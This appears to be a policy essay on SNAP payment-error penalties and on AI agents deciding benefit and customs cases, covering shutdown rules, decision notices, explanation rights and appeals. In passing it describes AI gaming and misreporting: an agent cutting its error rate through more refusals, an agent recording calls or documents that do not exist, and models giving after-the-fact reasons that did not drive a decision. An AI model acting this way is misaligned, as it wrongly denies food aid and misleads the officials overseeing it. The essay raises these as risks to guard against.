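Under a 2025 federal law, a state pays 5% of the cost of its SNAP benefits if its payment error rate is at least 6%, 10% if the rate is at least 8%, and 15% if the rate is at least 10%. Wrongful refusals do not count towards the rate, so they do not increase what the state pays.

Suppose a state distributes the same amount in benefits to each of 1,000 households. Of the money that goes to the 100 households with irregular earnings, 30% is paid in error, compared with 5% for the other 900. The overall error rate is 7.5%, so the state has to cover 5% of the cost of the benefits. If it finds reasons to refuse all 100 households with irregular earnings, its error rate falls to 5% and it covers none of the cost. The state therefore has an incentive to refuse these households even if every one of them is entitled to help.

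Chance also affects what a state pays. If the error rate were a simple share of 1,000 sampled cases, a state with a true rate of 7% could easily measure anything from 5.4% to 8.6%. It could then owe nothing, 5% or 10% of its benefit costs, a difference of up to $100 million for a state with a billion dollars of benefits. The real calculation weights errors by their size, but *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program's existence to chance* (Bauer and Schanzenbach, 2026) also finds that states' shares will vary considerably from year to year through chance alone. This gives a state close to a threshold a reason to push its error rate well below that threshold.

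States appear to be making SNAP harder to get. According to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *States Are Rushing to Respond As Congress’ SNAP Cost Shift Approaches*, legislators in 35 states introduced roughly 100 bills in 2026 in response to Congress's changes to SNAP. Bills in nine states would require all citizens who apply to document their citizenship. The center, a research group that campaigns against the cuts, says many of the bills could keep out eligible families, often without evidence that the bills would reduce payment errors.

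*Congress Must Delay SNAP Cost Shift to Stanch SNAP Participation Losses*, from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, reports that about 5.5 million people lost SNAP in the year after the law passed. Average enrolment in 2026 was on course to be 4.5 million lower than in 2025, while the Congressional Budget Office had predicted a fall of 2.8 million. The office had expected the new costs to have no effect on enrolment before 2028, and the center thinks the most likely reason for the difference is that states reacted early. But the law also tightened eligibility, and the office may have underestimated that effect. Enrolment figures do not show how many of those who left were still entitled to benefits.

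Supporters of the penalties argue that payment errors harm poor households too. Rachidi (2026), in *Why Congress Shouldn’t Change SNAP’s New Payment Error Approach*, says improper payments affect low-income households most. An underpaid family has less to eat, and an overpaid one may have to pay the money back. Turman (2026), in *States Are Working to Reduce SNAP Payment Errors*, objects to letting states with high error rates keep charging federal taxpayers for their errors. These are good reasons to penalise payment errors, but they don't justify exempting wrongful refusals from penalties.

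The way the rate works clearly gives states an incentive to refuse, but nobody has yet shown how many wrongful refusals it causes. The error rates for refusals in 2026 and 2027 will be better evidence than enrolment. APHSA (2026), the association of state human services agencies, says the 2025 rates mostly reflect how states worked before the law. Congress may also give states more time to reduce errors through a new farm bill, according to Marketplace's *New farm bill would give states more time to fix SNAP errors* (2026). A state that uses an AI agent should not judge it by payment errors alone, because an agent tuned to reduce them could do so by proposing more refusals.

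### When to stop the system, and who takes over

Before a state greatly increases automation in SNAP, it must tell the Food and Nutrition Service its backup plans in case the change causes significant problems. If the figures show harm, the service can require a formal plan of correction. But the rule sets no error rate at which the state must stop the system. An agency has to set its own limits, and it should do so before launch, when nobody yet has to defend the system's results. For example:

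| What happens | What the agency does |
|---|---|
| A daily test case gives the wrong outcome | Stops that type of decision until someone finds the cause |
| The agent records a phone call or document that does not exist | Stops all its decisions and searches the logs for other cases |
| An office's refusal rate passes its alarm | Holds new refusals while officials check 50 of them that day |
| Auditors find 23 or more errors in 540 cases | Stops the affected type of decision and audits another 540 |

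The second audit in the last row matters because a monthly check with a 6% false alarm rate gives a false alarm about once every 17 months. Stopping the system makes people wait longer for their money, so the agency should stop only the decisions in doubt where it can. If the fault affects refusals, the agent can often keep granting renewals that the registers support.

The manager on duty and the head of audit should each be able to stop the system without asking anyone. Neither should be judged on how quickly the agency adopts AI, as ministers in the United Arab Emirates are. Restarting the system should require a written explanation of the fault, a successful test of the repair, and approval from someone who did not build the system.

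The agency then needs enough people to do the agent's work. Suppose an office receives 400 claims per working day and its agent decides 340 of them. If an official needs 30 minutes for each claim, replacing the agent takes 170 hours of work a day, or about 24 officials. If the office can spare only ten, they can decide 140 of those claims a day, and the backlog grows by 200. After three weeks it reaches 3,000 claims, which would take the ten officials more than 21 working days to decide, so new applicants can expect to wait past SNAP's 30-day limit. Households that qualify for emergency help within seven days have to come first.

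To keep staff in practice, the agency can have them decide a random 5% of claims from start to finish all year round. This also lets the agency continually compare their decisions with the agent's. The agency should rehearse switching from the agent to staff at least once, because staff may find that they can no longer open a claim without the agent.

The new EU customs code treats goods as released if nobody selects them for a control in time, so an authority that switches off its AI risk system without a substitute could release dangerous consignments by default. The authority needs a simple rules engine on standby to select batteries, medicines and other listed goods for inspection, along with a random share of everything else.

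After any serious stop, the agency should publish what went wrong, how many people or consignments it affected and how long the fault lasted before anyone noticed. The UK AI Security Institute did something similar after its hacking test. Few if any such reports exist for AI agents that decide benefit claims or customs declarations, at least partly because so few of these agents are in use.

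## Notice, appeal and the correction of wrong decisions

Audits re-examine only a sample of cases, so most people who are wrongly refused have to contest the decision themselves. To do that, they need to know what the decision was based on.

Suppose the mother of two claims SNAP and the agent records her 900-dollar payslip as weekly, although her employer pays her every two weeks. The agent multiplies 900 by 4.3, the federal factor for weekly pay, and gets 3,870 dollars a month. Her real monthly income is 1,935 dollars. With an illustrative limit of 2,900 dollars for a household of three, the agent refuses a family that qualifies.

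### A poor notice and a good one

A poor notice might read:

> We have decided that you do not currently qualify for SNAP benefits because your household income is above the limit. You may have the right to appeal.

It agrees with the file, but it doesn't let her find the mistake. She will probably conclude that the limit is lower than she thought. A good notice for the same case might read:

> We refused your SNAP application of March 3 because we counted earnings of $3,870 a month. The limit for you and your two children is $2,900. We read $900 on your payslip of February 27 and recorded that your employer pays you every week ($900 × 4.3 = $3,870). If your employer pays you every two weeks, your earnings are $1,935 a month, which is below the limit. Software made this decision and no official has checked it. If anything here is wrong, you can call us or reply to this letter, and an official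 will look at your payslip again. You can also ask for a hearing within 90 days. Both are free, and you can see everything in your file.

The second paragraph is the most useful because it states the fact that would change the outcome. If a rules engine makes the final calculation, the agency can produce such a paragraph automatically by rerunning the calculation with each plausible pay frequency and listing those that would lead to an award.

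The applicant would still have to prove her pay frequency, for example with two payslips dated 14 days apart. This weakens the objection, which some officials will raise, that the notice tells dishonest applicants what to claim. The objection is stronger when the notice would reveal the signals an agency uses to detect fraud, which the agency may have good reason to keep secret.

### Why the stated reason may not be the real one

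A language model generates an explanation as it does any other text, by producing words that fit its input. If the agency asks why the agent refused a claim the day before, the model receives the file and the outcome and generates a reason that fits both. It has no access to the computation that produced the refusal, only to whatever text the system saved.

Suppose the woman's file also contains a register entry for a job she left last year. She was refused because of the wrong pay frequency, but the model may give an undeclared second job as the reason. She then spends two weeks getting proof that the job ended, and the agency refuses her again because her payslip is still recorded as weekly.

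Models also give wrong explanations of how they do much simpler tasks. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how one of the company's models added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum, while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one.

An explanation written after a decision may give a reason that played no part in it, whether a person or an AI agent made the decision. Under a rule from the 1943 *Chenery* case, American courts judge a federal agency's decision on the grounds the agency gave at the time, so its lawyers can't defend it with a better reason they think of later. An agency can safely let a model put the recorded reason into plain language for the decision letter, as long as the model doesn't choose the reason. Software can then check that every figure and rule in the letter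 also appears in the decision log.

### The right to an explanation in Europe

The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions about them. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025, in a case about a mobile phone contract costing 10 euros a month. An Austrian operator had refused the contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), the customer's credit score was good, so she could not tell from the score alone what had gone wrong.

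According to the court's press release, CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. It may be appropriate to say how far different data would have changed the result, as the good notice does for pay frequency. Giving the person an algorithm is not enough. A reason that a language model writes after the decision would not meet this standard unless it matched the actual reason.

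A benefit office that buys its agent from a supplier may want to withhold details as trade secrets. The court did not accept trade secrecy as an automatic reason to refuse. The office must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the claimant's interest in seeing it against the interest in keeping it secret and decides how much the claimant may see.

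An explanation requested under the GDPR can arrive too late to be of use, because an organisation normally has a month to answer the request and a claimant in Germany normally has a month to object to a benefit decision. An agency can avoid this by putting the main facts in the notice.

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a second right, to ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies when the decision is based on the system's output and has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for organisations that use such systems, stresses that the organisation using the system must provide the explanation, not the one that built the model. Unlike the GDPR right, the right also covers decisions in which an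 official took part. Like the act's other high-risk rules, it doesn't cover customs decisions about goods.

It is uncertain whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed until December 2027 the rules that classify listed systems as high-risk, but not Article 86, which has applied since August 2026. Until those rules apply, an agency can argue that it has no high-risk system to explain, so a claimant is safer relying on the GDPR.

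### Reconsideration, a hearing and money in the meantime

The quickest remedy is for an official to review the decision. The official should start from the payslip, because a reviewer who starts from the agent's list of facts will see "weekly", repeat the calculation and confirm the refusal. The official should also have had no part in the first decision and have the power to change it.

If the office does not correct a wrong decision itself, the claimant needs a decision-maker outside it. The leading American case is *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), about New Yorkers whose welfare payments the city wanted to stop. The city let them object in writing beforehand but gave them a hearing only afterwards. The Supreme Court held that the hearing must come first, because people who are still entitled to payments may otherwise have nothing to live on while they wait. Ho and colleagues quote the Court's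 statement that public assistance "is not mere charity".

The judgment also held that a fair hearing requires adequate notice with reasons, and that the recipient must be able to speak in person, bring a lawyer and question opposing witnesses. The decision-maker must be impartial, rely only on the law and the evidence at the hearing, and give reasons for the decision. Nobody can usefully cross-examine an AI agent. The nearest equivalent is probably to give the claimant the documents the agent relied on and have an official at the hearing who can explain the agent's log.

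In *Mathews*, six years after *Goldberg*, the court did not extend the rule to disability benefit, partly because that benefit does not depend on financial need. The court has also never settled whether first-time applicants have the same constitutional protection as people who already receive a benefit.

SNAP has similar rules. A household that asks for a hearing before a cut takes effect normally keeps its old benefit until the decision, or until its certification period ends. If it loses, it has to repay the difference, which may deter people who are unsure of their case. The woman in the example is a new applicant, so she receives nothing while she waits, and the state may take 60 days to decide. Paying her 300 dollars a month provisionally for those two months would cost the state at most 600 dollars, even if she lost and repaid nothing.

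In Germany, objecting to a cut by a jobcentre, which pays the basic income benefit, usually does not suspend the cut. To have it suspended, the claimant has to ask a social court for an urgent order. At the social court in Duisburg, ordinary suits took 13.65 months on average in 2025, and almost a fifth took two years or more, according to its annual report, *Pressebericht 2025* (2026). Urgent cases took 1.65 months. In an urgent case, the claimant only has to show that the claim is more likely than not to succeed, but must also show why it can't wait.

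### How many errors appeals correct

Suppose an agency refuses 100,000 claims and 4% of the refusals are wrong. If 5% of the 4,000 people wrongly refused appeal and 60% of those win, appeals correct 120 errors and leave 3,880 in place. These figures are illustrative, but their order of magnitude seems plausible given real ones.

German jobcentres received 501,667 objections in 2025, 78,310 more than in 2024, according to osna.fm's *Jobless Benefits Disputes and Lawsuits Surge in Germany*. Sell (2026) reports in *Zwischen Ebbe und Flut* that between a quarter and a third of completed objections succeeded at least in part. Of these, 51% succeeded because of a mistake or omission by the jobcentre. That implies very roughly 65,000 to 85,000 corrected agency errors in a year. The figures come from a study that claimants' organisations publicised, though the number of objections matches the official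 one.

Success rates in court depend heavily on which suits are counted. In Duisburg, claimants at least partly won 33.4% of all suits but only 17.2% of those about the basic income benefit. In Saxony, they won 21.22% of the suits that a court decided in 2025, according to Medienservice Sachsen. That rate excludes another 1,403 suits that agencies conceded without a ruling and 5,643 that claimants withdrew.

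In Britain, ministers reported in 2019 that claimants had appealed about 10% of some four million decisions on Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, and that tribunals had overturned about 5%. In Brazil, the ambiguous maternity question led to about one appeal for every ten automatic refusals in 2022.

If 10% of the wrongly refused people in the example appealed and half of them won, appeals would correct 200 of the 4,000 errors instead of 120. If 60% of appeals succeeded, 83% of the wrongly refused people would have to appeal for appeals to correct half of the errors. The real statistics don't show how many wrongly refused people appeal, because nobody has counted those who don't. Counting them would require a random audit of refusals.

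Ho and colleagues likewise argue that modern benefit systems can't depend on lawsuits by a few plaintiffs, like those in *Goldberg* and *Mathews*, to keep mass decisions lawful.

### AI on both sides of an appeal

AI is making it easier to appeal. Schmitz and colleagues cite a report that some German social courts largely attribute a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 to AI-written claims, but the 55% may well describe urgent applications only. At the court in Duisburg, urgent applications rose by 53.2%, from 705 to 1,080, while cases as a whole rose by only 13.4%. Across North Rhine-Westphalia, the state that includes Duisburg, ordinary suits rose by 9.29% to 66,308, according to Justiz NRW's *Geschäftsentwicklung der Klagen vor den Sozialgerichten* (2026).

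Social court cases have continued to rise. Sell reports that urgent cases against jobcentres rose 125% in the first seven months of 2026 from a year earlier. ntv's *KI-Anträge sorgen für Klagewelle am Sozialgericht* (2026) describes a court in northern Germany where urgent cases more than doubled, and links the increase to AI. The social courts in Hesse had almost 20% more cases in 2025, and the trend continued in the first quarter of 2026 (Sozialgerichtsbarkeit Hessen, 2026). In August the president of the Federal Social Court warned that urgent cases could block the system (Rath (2026), in *Künstliche Intelligenz vor Gericht*).

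AI is unlikely to be the only cause. Growing financial pressure on people with low incomes is another possible explanation, according to the study that Sell summarises. Germany also replaced its basic income benefit with a stricter one in 2026. In an answer published by the Bundestag, the federal government said it had no concrete findings showing a current increase in AI-written submissions. The Duisburg judges' account is more convincing because they see the submissions themselves, but they can't tell how many of these people would have gone to court without AI.

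According to the Duisburg court, people without a lawyer use AI to overcome language barriers or because they can't find a specialist. Germany has about 1,600 lawyers who specialise in social law, compared with more than 11,000 in employment law. Sell notes that under the state's scheme for people on low incomes, a lawyer earns 42 euros for advising a client and 102 euros for representing one against an authority. Judges have to read the AI-written submissions, even though they are often extremely long and some rely on invented laws or judgments.

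Better access to appeals would help people whom an agency has wrongly refused. In the illustrative example, 200 of them appeal and 120 win. About 280 correctly refused people would also have to appeal for the overall success rate to match the German rate of about one in four. If AI tripled appeals from both groups, total appeals would rise from 480 to 1,440 and corrected errors from 120 to 360, leaving 3,640 errors uncorrected. A tribunal that could not hire more judges would fall behind.

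In November 2026 the justice ministers of the German states called for measures against AI-generated urgent applications, possibly including a fee, according to taz (2026). Walsroder Zeitung's *Sozialgerichte* (2026) puts the national rise in urgent cases at 47%. A fee seems especially unsuitable for urgent cases, since many applicants go to court because they have no money. The judges' association NRV (2026) instead proposes easy online access to the courts with assistance. A form that asks for the contested letter, the missing amount and the date the rent is due would help a judge more than thirty pages of AI-generated argument would.

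Tribunals use AI too. In 2024 Nevada agreed to pay Google about 1.4 million dollars for a system that reads transcripts of unemployment appeal hearings and recommends a decision. Faster decisions help people without a wage, and officials said the system could cut the time to write one from several hours to as little as five minutes. They also said a human referee would review each decision.

The referee may approve a plausible draft that gets a fact wrong, such as why the claimant left a job. The claimant may be unable to correct the error later, because a Nevada court reviewing the case generally has to accept findings of fact supported by evidence. If the agency and the tribunal used related models, the tribunal might also repeat the original misreading. A tribunal can reduce both risks by having the referee write down the key facts before seeing the draft.

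### Appeals in customs

An importer can often avoid a dispute by asking for an advance ruling, a binding answer about a product's code or origin. The WTO's Trade Facilitation Agreement, in force since 2017, requires members to issue these rulings. The EU issues binding decisions on classification, origin and, more recently, customs value, and the new customs code brings the rules for all three together, according to the Council of the European Union. A ruling that puts the PLA filament under 3916.90 would normally bind the authority and the importer for three years. The broker's agent would then look up the ruling instead of classifying each consignment again.

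An importer without a ruling is still protected by the right to be heard. Under the EU's 2013 code, the importer normally has 30 days to respond before the authority makes an adverse decision. That is enough time to measure a strand of filament and send the result.

The agreement also requires that anyone who receives a customs decision can appeal to a higher or independent authority, to a court, or to both, and is given reasons that make an appeal possible. "High risk score" would hardly meet that condition, because the importer of a held consignment needs to know whether the problem is the price, the code or a missing licence.

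In the United States, importers mainly challenge a duty by filing a protest within 180 days of liquidation, the point at which customs makes the duty on an entry final. The agency has up to two years to decide. An importer can ask for a faster decision and, if the agency doesn't answer within 30 days, treat the protest as refused and go to the Court of International Trade. The importer must pay the duty before suing.

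Under the new EU customs code, if an authority misses its deadline on an application, such as one for a ruling, the application counts as refused so that the applicant can appeal. Goods count as released if the authority fails to select them for a control in time. An agent that stalls is therefore less dangerous to an importer than to a benefit claimant, who may have no decision to contest.

Money can also repair a delayed shipment more easily than a lost income. If the dispute over the filament concerns only 1,290 euros of duty, the importer can usually give a guarantee for that amount, take the goods and contest the duty later. Even a ten-day hold mostly means storage fees and a late delivery, which a business can often insure against or pass on to customers. A family that goes without food money for ten days has no guarantee to offer, and back payment doesn't undo the missed meals. A shipment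 delay is harder to repair when the goods are perishable, or when one container holds most of a small trader's stock. Customs should not release a battery that may catch fire, even if the importer offers a guarantee.

### Correcting everyone affected by one fault

Appeals are much more valuable if the agency treats each successful one as evidence of a wider fault. Suppose the 4,000 wrongful refusals come from 20 faults that each affect 200 people. If 5% of those people appeal and 60% of the appeals succeed, each person has a 3% chance of appealing and winning. The chance that a fault produces no successful appeal is then 0.97²⁰⁰, or about 0.2%. Appeals that correct only 3% of the errors would therefore reveal nearly every fault, although most errors confined to a single file would still go undetected.

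When the woman wins, the office should first describe the fault using recorded facts, in this case pay recorded as "weekly" with payslips dated 14 days apart. It then searches all its decisions for this pattern, including those made by earlier versions of the agent. After correcting the pay frequency, it reruns the rules engine and sorts the cases into those with no change, those it underpaid or refused, and those it overpaid. Officials check a sample before the office sends any money or letters.

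The office should reopen these cases without waiting for applications. Federal SNAP rules already require a state that finds it has wrongly withheld benefits to restore them without any action by the household. Restoration normally covers no more than the previous 12 months, so a family can permanently lose a year of benefits if the agency takes two years to find the fault. German law requires authorities to withdraw an unlawful refusal of a social benefit even after the deadline for objecting has passed. Back payments generally cover up to four years, but only one year for the basic income benefit.

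When Brazil corrected its rule on disability assistance, by contrast, it left the people already refused to apply again, appeal or sue.

Back payment may not cover all the losses. Children in SNAP households automatically qualify for free school meals, so the wrongly refused family may also have paid for school meals. Some people will have moved, and the agency may need other registers to find them.

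Bulk correction can also create debts. If the agent had recorded pay received every two weeks as twice-monthly pay, the same search would find thousands of households that received about 32 dollars a month too much. Federal rules generally require states to claim this money back even when the agency made the mistake, though states can reduce a debt that a household can't afford. Where the law allows it, the agency should waive debts from overpayments that people had no way of noticing.

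The EU's 2013 customs code already requires an authority that discovers within three years that it charged too much duty to repay the excess without waiting for an application. If an agent's mistake about the filament's origin cost the importer 1,290 euros on one consignment a month, the refund after three years would be 46,440 euros.

### What Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands repaid

| | Refunds | Compensation | Timing |
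|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | About A$751 million | A$112 million, then a further A$475 million | Refunds from July 2020; settlements in 2021 and 2025 |
| MiDAS | About US$21 million | US$20 million | Refunds by 2017; final court approval in January 2024 |
| Dutch childcare benefit | Part of the compensation | At least €30,000 for each recognised parent | From 2021; many claims for further losses still open in 2025 |

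Australia's refunds were the simplest to pay, because the government had records of the debts based on averaging and of what people had repaid. It began returning the money about eight months after it stopped averaging. Compensation took longer. The first settlement of A$112 million came to about A$294 for each of the 381,000 people who had paid, before legal costs. The government agreed to a further A$475 million in September 2025, almost six years after averaging had stopped, and after the royal commission had shown how much officials knew.

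In Michigan, people who had already got their money back still had to sue over the harm the seizures had done. The state argued that they had sued too late and could not claim damages, but its supreme court rejected both arguments. The state settled for US$20 million in October 2022. By the time a judge gave final approval, more than eight years had passed since the state stopped using MiDAS to make decisions without human involvement. A little over 3,000 people shared the settlement, far fewer than the state had wrongly accused using MiDAS, because the case covered only those whose money it had taken.

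The Dutch government chose a flat payment of €30,000 so that parents would not have to prove every loss. The National Ombudsman had called in 2017 for compensation for more than 200 families, but the payments began only in 2021. Parents had to come forward themselves, and officials then had to establish who had been a victim. By 2025 nearly 70,000 had applied and the authorities had recognised more than 40,000 as victims, at a cost of at least €1.2 billion. Parents who had lost a home or a business could ask for more, but only through a second procedure in which they had to document their losses, sometimes from a decade or more earlier.
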